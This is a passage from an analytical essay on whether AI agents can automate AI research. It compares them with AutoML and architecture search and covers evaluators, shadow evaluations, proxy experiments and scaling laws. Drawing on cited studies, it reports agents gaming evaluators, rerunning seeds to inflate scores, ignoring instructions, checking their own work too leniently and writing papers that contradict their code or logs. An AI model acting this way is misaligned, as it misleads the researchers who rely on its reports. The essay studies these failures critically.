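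$$\eta^2=\frac{\text{variation between architecture groups}}{\text{total variation}}$$

An agent that kept trying one very poor architecture could raise this share without improving anything. In Li's data, the top 100 experiments all used the same video feature extractor, and 92 of the bottom 100 used extractors from a single family trained on still images. When Li took equal numbers of experiments from each group, the share fell from 94% to 50%. Among experiments that used the winning extractor, 3.5% was explained by the next architectural choice, which was the component that handles time.

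In the second dataset, architecture explained 75% of the variation. Li presents this as confirmation, but those 31 configurations were drawn at random. If random choices give a similar result, the statistic reflects the search space and is little evidence of the agents' skill.

Most of the improvement over the whole campaign came from fixing bugs. For thousands of experiments, the software silently ignored some of the agents' settings. For example, it used one pooling method whatever the settings file specified, so the other pooling options on the menu had no effect. The agents could not check this, and a human had to find the faults. After the fixes, the agents proposed one idea from outside the original menu, combining three feature extractors, and its best version came tenth.

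Li also reports that after 50 experiments the agents reached an average precision (a score where 1 is perfect) of 0.985, against 0.965 for random configurations. But the same paper gives 0.9245 as the best result of the whole campaign, which is lower than either figure, so it is hard to tell whether the comparison is evidence that the agents choose well.

### A model that builds the space

Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, separated the model's contribution from that of the search more cleanly. In their system, AgentNAS, a language model first proposes up to 160 complete networks, and the best becomes the seed. The model then turns the seed into a scaffold with up to 20 slots and writes up to eight alternative modules for each slot. This gives at most $8^{20}$, or about $10^{18}$, combinations, roughly the size of the DARTS space. Finally, a conventional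 search tries up to 160 of these combinations.

Jeong and colleagues also ran the process from a fixed, published network to see how much the seed mattered. They compared it with einspace, an earlier method that searches a space generated by a human-written grammar. The table gives the percentage test errors for the five tasks that completed.

| Task | Fixed network, no search | Fixed network, einspace, 500 trials | Fixed network, model-built space, 160 trials | Model's own seed, 160 trials |
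|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 71.65 | 66.37 | 53.51 | 45.08 |
| CIFARTile | 52.87 | 39.35 | 21.99 | 11.20 |
| Chesseract | 40.65 | 39.69 | 40.19 | 33.84 |
| Language | 7.40 | 3.16 | 3.35 | 0.85 |
| NinaPro | 7.13 | 6.37 | 6.68 | 8.35 |

With a third of the trials, the model-built space did much better than the grammar on two tasks and slightly worse on three. Letting the model design its own seed helped more, on every task but NinaPro. The model also chose the training settings for its seed, so Jeong and colleagues checked whether those explained the difference. On CIFARTile, they took the model's first proposed network and let the model tune only the training settings for 160 trials, which cut the error from 69.64% to 57.23%. Searching over architectures and settings together cut it to 11.20%. Unlike Li's percentages, these results directly compare what each kind of change achieves,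 and architecture mattered far more here.

Once the model had built a space around its own seed, the choice of search method made little difference. Random search did better on three of six tasks and evolution on the other three. Random search in the model's space reached 11.28% error on CIFARTile after 160 tries, compared with 69.10% after 1,000 tries in the einspace grammar. So, as with the expert-built spaces of 2019, most of the useful work was done before the search began. Here, though, a model did that work separately for each task, sometimes without information about what the data represented.

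The search still significantly improved the seed on three of six tasks over ten repetitions, although by less than the headline results suggest. On Spherical, the main run improved from 45.08% to 38.71%, but the average improved only from 47.42% to 45.21%.

The clearest failure came on Darcy Flow, a physics task. Three Claude models all proposed the same type of network, a Fourier neural operator. Claude Sonnet was free to include other operations in its search space, but every alternative it listed for the central layers kept the same basic operation, so the search could not replace it and found no improvement. The larger Claude Opus included a different operation, and the search selected it.

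### A limit in the model's habits

Karpathy's remark that his agent defaults to "something resembling hyperparameter tuning" unless told otherwise fits this evidence fairly well. It was an informal observation about one setup, but Pelleriti and colleagues found the same preference in five models on quite different tasks. AgentNAS shows that the preference isn't fixed, since its models supply architectures when instructed to. Even Li's agents were explicitly told to keep their experiments diverse.

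The loop may also encourage tuning. A new architecture often needs a different learning rate before it performs well, and autoresearch discards any change that doesn't lower the loss within five minutes. An agent that has learned this from its log would reasonably prefer small adjustments. Karpathy's remark is therefore consistent with either a habit of the model or a reasonable response to the rules.

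Open code removes the old limit but leaves a softer one in what the model tends to propose. The model's habits come largely from published human work, so its weights bring back the human prior that AutoML-Zero tried to eliminate. This limit is much easier to change than a fixed list. Karpathy got new architectural code by pointing his agent to another project, and on Darcy Flow a stronger model supplied the missing option. The models in these experiments are also older than the best ones now, and newer models may have different habits.

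For premise 3, the search-space argument therefore applies only in a weaker form. It gives little reason to discount forecasts in which agents make progress by combining and adapting known methods, since a model trained on the literature is well suited to that. It is a stronger objection to forecasts that depend on methods unlike anything published, because the model's prior helps less there and the odds of success are closer to AutoML-Zero's.

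## Who decides what counts as better

An agent that can write any program still needs a way to tell which programs are better. In AutoML, people always supplied that measure. Zoph and Le rewarded their controller only for accuracy, so the search would not favor a network half the size of an equally accurate one unless someone added size to the reward.

### What an evaluator does

In the notation used for search spaces, the search looks for the design with the highest score:

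$$a^*=\arg\max_{a\in A} f(a)$$

People usually want something a little different from a high score, such as a useful model. Let $g(a)$ measure how well design $a$ meets that goal, and suppose the score $f(a)$ is always within $\varepsilon$ of $g(a)$. The winner $a^*$ is then at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the truly best design $b$, because $a^*$ scored at least as high as $b$, and the score can overstate $a^*$ and understate $b$ by at most $\varepsilon$ each. But if the score is badly wrong about even a few designs, $\varepsilon$ is too large for this guarantee to be useful, and a powerful search is likely to find those designs.

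Code evolution, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and an evaluator selects the best, works the same way. Romera-Paredes and colleagues restricted FunSearch to problems that are easy to evaluate, even if hard to solve. The cap set problem qualifies because a program can quickly check a proposed set and count its points. The user also chooses which cases to test and how to combine their scores.

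AlphaEvolve's evaluator is fixed too, so its users have to specify it correctly. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with the system over three months. The mathematicians often worked out what they wanted only after seeing what the system did with their first goal, which they then revised. AlphaEvolve also sometimes found programs that raised their score without solving anything, for example by returning an unexpected type of data that the evaluator scored incorrectly. People then had to notice the error and correct the scoring.

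Newer systems keep the same division. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) describes one in which a coding agent can write new programs but, by default, can't even read the evaluator's code. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) concludes that this approach works only in the parts of science that have evaluators.

### Verifiable tasks and open-ended research

A task is verifiable if a program can score its result against a metric fixed in advance. In open-ended research, the researcher must also choose the hypotheses, the evidence that would settle them and the standard of success. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) classes both AlphaEvolve and autoresearch as work on verifiable tasks. Whether a task is verifiable has little to do with how difficult it is. The cap set problem is verifiable, yet in 2023 nobody knew the exact answer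 beyond six dimensions.

Some tasks are hard to classify. Lowering a model's loss, for example, is verifiable once someone has chosen the text, the training budget and the unit, as Karpathy did with val_bpb. But computing val_bpb can't show whether a lower loss on that text is worth having.

The design of a new benchmark is harder to verify. A program can check that a benchmark's grader agrees with human graders, but not that the questions measure an ability anyone cares about. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) had language models write evaluations for 20 AI agents. In the simpler setups, between 35% and 75% of these evaluations relied on counting keywords. One scored travel itineraries by looking for 30 action verbs, so "the museum was closed" scored as well as a detailed plan for a visit. Specialized guidance on evaluation reduced the share to 20%.

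The decision to abandon a research direction is the hardest of the three to verify. A rule such as "stop after 50 runs without improvement" is easy to program, but someone has to choose the 50, and repeated failures may only mean that the experiments were too small. *AutoResearch: Insight In, Hallucination Out* (2026), which presents a different system from Karpathy's, reports that its agents could decide when to continue, revise or terminate an experiment. But the studies that showed this had a measurable objective or a benchmark, so a lack of progress was measurable.

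Most research projects contain both open-ended and verifiable tasks. People can make an open-ended task verifiable by choosing a measure, but it is difficult to choose a good one.

### The shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on open-ended research by giving an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asking the paper's authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent couldn't find the answer online, and the reviewers had already spent months on the same question.

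They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The Personas paper examines whether researchers can break down a language model's personality into separate traits, then measure and control them by changing the model's weights. The TabPFN paper concerns models that make predictions from tables of data without training for each new table. It examines how to build an alarm that detects, without knowing the right answers, when such a model has become less accurate on new data.

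Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that gives the model tools and organizes its work. The agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls, additional credit for GPUs, its own virtual computer and full web access. It could also request reviews from three outside AI reviewing tools and from a subagent that saw only the finished paper.

The authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
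|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The agents did all the research engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The team intervened three times: to patch a bug in OpenClaw, to extend the deadline from five days to six, and to ask for a more readable rewrite. The agents did better than the team's collaborators had expected. Nine of 11 had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve.

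From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five ways in which the agents failed:

- Poor judgment about what makes research publishable: the agents tested ideas on small datasets that were synthetic or picked by hand, then presented weak negative results as substantial findings.
- Uncreative responses to problems: the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors raised later. The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
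- Ineffective backtracking: the TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally new one in the 100-odd hours it had left.
- Poor awareness of resources: both agents left more than half of their model credit unspent, and one declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.
- Instruction drift: the agents acknowledged rules about exploration time and then ignored them. The Personas agent had planned 36 to 48 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit.

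The TabPFN run shows how hard it is to rule out a research direction. None of the warning signals the agent tried inside the model worked, and Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed the paper, agreed from his own experience that those signals don't work. But the agent also concluded that no internal signal could work, though its experiments gave little evidence about the ones it hadn't tested. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

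Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN test with a second model and scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, and saw nearly all the same failures. This agent mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and leaving little for testing its best candidate at scale or writing the paper. It did improve on the earlier runs by finding a real dataset in which the data had shifted to new conditions, whereas the others had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

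Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had their own preferred answers to the questions and were coauthors of the evaluation. Some of the core team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The task may also have encouraged weak negative results, since the agent had to hand in a paper. The reviewers' objections were specific enough that the papers are still unlikely to have been good, but the results are a poor basis for estimating how often agents fail at research in general.

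### A written standard and newer models

Both models in the shadow evaluations now have stronger successors. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested some of these successors, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 15 open problems, mostly in physics, chemistry and materials science. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, each proposed follow-ups to their own papers and wrote down the conditions a successful follow-up would have to meet. About half of the problems had no single metric to optimize. For instance, one was to find the point at which a theory of plasma stops predicting simulation results.

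The agents could read all the conditions in advance, but none of the 135 submissions met every one, and 114 failed the honesty check, usually because the paper didn't match its code or reported numbers that contradicted the logs. Newer models passed this check more often. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of 15 problems, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Opus 5.5 passed on four, compared with none for Opus 5.

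The overall score was zero partly because a submission failed if it missed a single condition, and 128 of the 135 lacked some required file or record. GPT-6 Astra met about 84% of the conditions specific to each problem, although it was also the judge. But 83 submissions also missed the scientific targets, which is more serious than a missing file or record.

Lee and colleagues read 64 of the runs and found that agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58 and had given up on fixing a known shortfall in 34. In one run, Claude Fable 5 built a checker to confirm that it had completed every experiment. It copied the checker's list of experiments from the launch program, which had left out four of the planned ones, so the checker reported that 41 out of 41 experiments were complete.

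These results show that some of the agents' failure in the shadow evaluations evidently comes from weak self-checking over long projects. The usual reading is that agents failed because nobody had told them what counted as success, but if that were the only cause, writing it down should have fixed most of the problem. Weak self-checking is a more ordinary defect, and newer models already show less of it.

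### AI reviewers as the metric

A reliable AI reviewer would turn open-ended research into a verifiable task, because developers could use its verdict as $f$ to train or select agents. Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in this, since the AI reviews rejected their agents' bad papers. But all the papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger sample of 117 papers, written by three agents that each made three attempts at 13 topics in computer science. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automatic reviewer that reads only the manuscript, gave the Claude papers an average of 5.45 out of 10. On 200 human papers submitted to ICLR 2025, another major conference, it gave accepted papers an average of 5.59 and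 rejected ones 5.34. By that measure, Claude's papers were about as good as a typical human submission.

The comparison depends on a reviewer that can barely distinguish the human papers the conference accepted from those it rejected. Its scores for the two groups differ by only 0.25 points, about a third of the usual spread within either group, and it would have accepted 52% of the rejected papers. Human reviewers' scores differed by 1.52 points, but this somewhat overstates their advantage because the conference used their reviews to decide what to accept.

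Zhang and colleagues then had AI reviewers look at the code and logs alongside each manuscript, and every agent's average score fell by 0.42 to 0.86 points. They also inspected all the papers themselves. In 77% of the Kimi papers, the manuscript did not match the underlying files, compared with 31% for Claude and 5% for GPT-5.4. About half the papers had underpowered experiments, which used, for example, a single small dataset or one random seed. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers would get into a top conference.

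A reviewer that sees only the manuscript is therefore a poor evaluator for a search. It rewards polished writing and plausible framing, which an agent can produce without doing the experiment. This is the case where $f$ is badly wrong about some designs, and optimizing against it would probably produce more papers with no experiment behind them. Reviewers do better with access to the code. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which agents reviewed one another's studies, and concludes that they checked reliably when they ran the code but had few new ideas.

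Evidence from the last few months is more mixed. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports a study by Wei and colleagues of 1,404 conference submissions, in which eight AI models together failed to mention between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had noted. Both findings can be true, because an AI review can be more useful than a human one and still miss faults that an agent under pressure to raise its score would learn to exploit.

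### Can agents supply their own standard?

People who expect agents to automate research can reply that models will learn to choose objectives, as they learn other tasks. Some evidence supports this. *Materials science in the era of large language models* describes Eureka, in which a language model wrote reward functions for training simulated robots and beat expert-written ones on a large majority of tasks. However, Eureka chose among these rewards by measuring how well the trained robots performed, for instance by how long they stayed upright. The model invented a better intermediate metric, but people still supplied the final one. This is useful, and it could carry over to AI research wherever a trusted final measure exists.

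Bäuerle and colleagues gave their mathematicians an assistant that drafts an evaluator from a plain-language description. Both the drafts and the users' descriptions were sometimes wrong at first, so people tested and corrected them before starting a long run. The assistant writes the metric, but people still have to decide whether it measures what they meant.

Another version of the reply is that models can acquire taste, a sense of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, from the record of what human researchers chose. Si, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, measured how closely an agent's choices match those of people. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the ideas behind 152 papers that ICLR 2026 had selected for talks and asked it to plan the experiments. On a scale from 0 to 1, its plans scored 0.52 for matching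 the papers' experimental objectives, but only 0.33 for matching how the papers evaluated their results. It tended to default to common models and standard metrics.

A low score here doesn't mean the plans were bad, since there may be several good ways to test an idea. Sonnet 4.5 is also an old model, which Si and colleagues picked because its training data ended before the papers appeared. The model's tendency to choose standard metrics is more informative than its score. An agent that picks its own metric from the published ones still depends on human objectives, much as a model's habits can narrow an open search space.

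The strongest reply is that people do choose the objective, but that this doesn't matter much. Much of AI progress shows up in a few numbers that researchers already trust, such as pretraining loss, training speed and the cost of running a model. If agents can keep improving those, they might speed up the field considerably without choosing a research question. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agree that progress on such measures has been fast and expect it to continue, but they doubt that it will lead to explosive progress overall. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research, and they did not design their experiments to find out.

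So the claim about objectives in premise 3 still holds, but how much it matters depends on the forecast. It is a weak reason to discount a forecast that agents will make training much cheaper, because a good metric for that already exists, and a better reason to discount one that they will take over the direction of research. Even there, AutoML's record is thin evidence, because nobody used AutoML to choose objectives. The evidence that agents are bad at choosing objectives comes from the experiments of 2026.

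### What independence from human objectives would look like

Research agents will always depend on people to some extent, because the companies that run them do so for their own reasons. Human researchers also work toward an employer's aims. A useful measure of an agent's independence is therefore how little people need to specify. At present they usually specify a metric, or at least a research question. An agent would be much more independent if it could start from a broad aim, such as making models more reliable on long tasks, and work out the research question and the metric itself.

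In a convincing test, the agent would record its question and its standard of success before seeing any results. Experts would then judge its work alongside human work with the same aim, without knowing which was which, and the developers would report every attempt, including the failures. This would fix the main weaknesses of the shadow evaluations and show whether AI reviewers can tell good research from bad.

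Researchers could test metrics that agents invent in a similar way. If an agent designed a new benchmark for small models, for example, researchers could check whether it predicted larger models' performance in real use better than existing benchmarks did. To test agents' decisions to give up, researchers could continue a random sample of the directions that agents had abandoned and count how many worked.

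## Cheap experiments that stand in for expensive ones

Even a good metric is of little use to a search if each measurement takes too much time or compute. The definitive test of a change to a frontier model is a full training run, which can take three months or more according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). In three months, an autoresearch agent could finish about 26,000 five-minute runs on one GPU. Automated search therefore relies on proxy evaluation, which uses a smaller test, such as a short run of a small model, to predict the result of a full one. Premise 2 lists the time and compute needed for evaluation among the reasons AutoML gained so little. Agents have the same problem unless their proxies predict full-scale results better than those in NAS did.

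### Ranking designs with a cheap test

NAS researchers had four main shortcuts, and they often combined them:

- Fewer epochs: the program stops training after a few passes over the data. This favors designs that learn quickly over designs that end up better.
- Smaller networks: the search tests a narrow or shallow version of each design, and people enlarge the winner afterward.
- Smaller datasets: the search runs on CIFAR-10, for example, although the finished network is meant for larger photographs.
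- Shared weights: one big network contains every candidate as a part, and the program trains it only once. Each candidate borrows its weights from the big network, so it needs no training of its own. But the borrowed weights are a compromise among all the candidates and suit some better than others.

A proxy doesn't have to predict the final score. It only has to put the designs in the right order, and rank correlation measures how well it does this. For Spearman's version, rank $n$ designs by proxy score and again by true score, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of design $i$. Then

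$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

Here is an invented example with five designs.

| Design | Accuracy after a short run | Accuracy after full training | Proxy rank | True rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71.0 | 95.0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 70.5 | 94.6 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 72.0 | 94.0 | 1 | 3 |
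| D | 69.0 | 93.1 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 67.0 | 92.0 | 5 | 5 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so $\rho = 1 - 36/120 = 0.7$. The proxy puts eight of the ten possible pairs in the right order. But it picks C, which learns fast and then levels off one point below A. The correlation measures agreement across the whole ranking, although mostly the top matters for a search.

### Why a longer search makes the error worse

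Trying more designs gives the proxy more chances to be wrong in a design's favor. Suppose each proxy score is the design's true quality plus random noise, both normally distributed, and that the ordinary correlation between score and quality is 0.7. Let $m_n$ be the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The best of $n$ designs then has an expected quality of $m_n$, while the design with the highest proxy score has an expected quality of only $0.7\,m_n$ and an expected proxy score of $m_n/0.7$. In units of the standard deviation of true quality:

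| Designs tried | Quality of the best design | Quality of the design picked | Proxy score of the design picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.81 | 1.66 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 3.58 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 4.63 |

More searching still finds better designs here. But the gap between the best design and the one picked grows from 0.35 to 0.97, and the proxy overestimates the quality of the picked design by 0.85 after five tries and by 2.36 after a thousand.

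Errors that aren't random can do more damage. If a proxy ranks 1,000 designs perfectly except that it puts the worst one first, its rank correlation with the true ranking is still 0.994, but a search that selects the proxy's top design will select the worst one.

The usual remedy is to retest the top-scoring designs. In the five-design example, fully training the top two would be enough to find A. In Kahn's account, Karpathy expects something similar at the big AI companies, with swarms of agents tuning small models and then "promot[ing] the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales".

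Some components found by searches at Google lost their advantage outside the tests used to select them. This happened to Swish in Shazeer's Transformer and to Lion on some large language datasets.

### Transfer from small models in agents' work

Autoresearch uses two of the NAS shortcuts, a small model and a short run. Karpathy reported that changes his agent found on a 12-layer model carried over to a 24-layer one, which is the source of the 11% speedup. The changes did transfer, but only over a small increase in scale, since the larger model was also fairly small. He conceded that the work is "a lot more complex at scale of course" but considers the rest "just engineering". In his view, agents can improve any metric that takes little compute to evaluate or has a proxy that takes less, such as training a smaller network. The main uncertainty is whether such a proxy exists for a frontier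 model.

Anthropic has tried a transfer over a much longer distance. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described nine agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.6, that worked in parallel on weak-to-strong supervision. The problem is to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. The measure is the performance gap recovered:

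$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's score}-\text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{score with correct labels}-\text{weak teacher's score}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

The agents proposed methods, trained models, shared their findings on a forum and submitted predictions to a server that returned the score. Each started from a different, deliberately vague research direction, because agents without one soon settled on similar ideas. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

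The teacher in these experiments had half a billion weights and the student had four billion. The researchers chose such small models partly to keep each training run under two hours. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, reports that when the researchers moved the best method to other tasks, it scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. A second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

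The researchers then tested one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this method as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical account, it had scored 0.78 on the small models. Wen and colleagues report no production test of the method that scored 0.97.

The method relied on the model's own preferences between two answers, which were too weak on production data to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured the preferences badly, since they only asked the model for a one-token choice. One failed attempt is weak evidence that such findings don't transfer in general, but it fits their observation elsewhere that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data.

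Small models can also make good ideas look bad. Most research directions that involved reinforcement learning or in-context learning failed because the small models weren't capable enough, and Wen and colleagues think these directions might work on more capable models. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations took a similar risk when they rejected hypotheses based on results from small datasets they had made themselves.

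The agents could submit as often as they liked, so they could also pick submissions that scored well by chance. In an extreme case, an agent trained many models that differed only in their random seed, kept the best one and used it to train the next generation.

A follow-up in August 2026 had more success with transfer. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten faults in small models, such as deception and flattery, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The best methods still reduced the faults in models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

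The scoring probably helped, since results did not generalize when agents optimized a single benchmark. An agent had to improve three to five benchmarks together, and its score was the geometric mean of the improvements, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The researchers then used a benchmark the agents had never seen to choose which of the leading methods to test on larger models.

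Even so, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of about 150 noisy scores is biased upward. Of the 39 methods their monitor flagged for cheating, 26 involved rerunning the same model in the hope of a higher score. Their check for side effects was also coarse. It could detect only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points, so it passed all ten winning methods even though each reduced the models' ability to follow instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

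Some tests take so little compute that a search can run them on the target model instead of a proxy. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and tried more than 50 solutions directly on that model in about 60 hours. The best solution used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of the model's behavior, compared with 72% for the released version. Nobody can pretrain a frontier model 50 times in this way, so proxies matter most for pretraining.

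### Gains that grow with scale

According to a widely used 2024 estimate, better algorithms made language-model pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where this gain came from. They replaced components of a small modern Transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The components included the activation function, the normalization, the learning-rate schedule and the optimizer. For most components, the older version required less than twice as much compute.

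The gains also overlapped. Together, the improvements, including the switch from the LSTM, an older recurrent architecture, to the Transformer, made the small model 7.9 times more efficient, rather than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate gains.

They then trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes up to 29 million weights. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating this trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. Measured logarithmically, 88% of that gain comes from the move to the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, two changes whose value depends on scale. The extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude and is sensitive to how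 well they tuned the LSTM, so the exact factors are uncertain.

The other components helped about equally at every size tested, so a short run of a small model is a reasonable way to find improvements of that kind. Many of the changes agents make in autoresearch are similar. But these improvements were a minor part of past progress, and a change whose value grows with scale can look ordinary in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues infer that a shortage of compute would make such scale-dependent changes harder to discover and to use.

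Gundlach and colleagues' own measurements soften this conclusion a little. The Transformer was already ahead in their small runs, so a search based on those runs would have picked the right architecture but badly underestimated its advantage. The researchers also raise the possibility, without reporting an example, that some methods do worse at small scale and better at large scale. A search based on small runs would reject such methods.

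The findings matter for forecasts because most estimates of algorithmic progress ignore scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that progress is the same at every scale, for lack of data to test the alternative. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, in which the scale-independent gain was about 2.6-fold from 2012 to 2023, or about 9% a year. The 2024 estimate implies a 2.7-fold gain every year.

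Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the strongest reply in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They accept that the usual model of progress is wrong, but suggest that the improvements favored large scale because AI companies kept getting more compute and looked for ways to use it. If compute stopped growing, or if an agent had to improve AI with a fixed amount, research might turn to methods that get more out of small runs. This is plausible, and academic labs already work this way to some extent, but nobody has shown how much progress such a shift would yield.

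### What scaling laws add

A NAS proxy usually tested each design at one size. A scaling law comes from a series of runs at increasing sizes, to which researchers fit a curve such as

$$L(C)=L_\infty+aC^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the compute for training, $L_\infty$ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the loss approaches it.

Fitting a curve can identify a promising method that researchers would reject after a single small run. Suppose an old method has $\alpha=0.05$ and a new one has $\alpha=0.06$, but in the smallest run the new method's loss is 10% further above the floor. Researchers who looked only at this run would discard the new method. With 100 times the compute, its loss is only 5% further above the floor than the old method's. The two curves cross at $1.1^{1/0.01}$, or about 14,000 times the compute of the smallest run, and beyond that point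 the new method has the lower loss. Researchers who fitted both curves could predict this without doing the large run.

This works only if the curve keeps its shape beyond the runs used to fit it, and the best-known early scaling law shows how that assumption can fail. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing extra compute between a larger model and more data. As Gundlach and colleagues recount, later researchers found that the runs had been too small, that the count of weights had left out the embeddings (the part of the model that represents tokens), and that every run had used the same warmup period. Developers who followed the rule trained on too little data. Within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, their rule is nearly as efficient as the corrected rule of 2022, known as Chinchilla, but it gets worse outside that range. At 2023 compute budgets,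 switching to the corrected rule was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute.

Each method also needs good settings at every size, or the curve reflects poor tuning instead of the method itself. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with SGD, a simple optimizer, at batch sizes above 128. They concede that better settings might shrink some of the gaps they measured. An agent that proposes a new architecture would have to repeat this tuning at each size, which would leave less compute for trying other ideas.

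Scaling laws are therefore most reliable for pretraining loss, for methods similar to those already in use, and for moderate increases in scale. They help much less when a method depends on an ability that small models lack. If reinforcement learning fails on every small model, as it mostly did for Wen and colleagues' agents, there is no trend to extrapolate.

### The dispute over compute for experiments

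A company with a million agents can test their ideas with little compute if small experiments predict large ones well, but otherwise most of the agents will be waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure which case is closer to the truth, using data on staff, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily research labor can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is above 1, progress can keep accelerating on fixed compute, provided that new ideas don't get harder to find too quickly, while if it is below 1, the shortage eventually holds research back however many agents are added.

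The answer depended almost entirely on how they defined compute. When they counted all research compute, the elasticity was 2.58. They also tried counting only the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run:

$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}}$$

Here $K_{\text{research}}$ is the compute used for research, $K_{\text{training}}$ is the compute used to train frontier models, and $x$ is the benefit of extrapolating from smaller runs. If experiments at a thousandth of the frontier scale produced accurate results, $x$ would be 1,000. With this definition, the elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra labor would add almost nothing without extra experiments.

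A large $x$ would not remove this limit, because a constant factor multiplies the number of experiments only once. To keep accelerating research on fixed compute, agents would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs. So the dispute about compute is largely about how much proxies can improve.

The data are too thin to settle it. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they had to assume that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. An estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts experiments at 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs at only 10%. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote that later paper, which calls their earlier result inconclusive.

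Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, also find the evidence mixed. They observe that small experiments may reveal little about the frontier, but that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs. For the second point they cite two scaling-law papers, including the 2020 paper whose rule later needed correcting.

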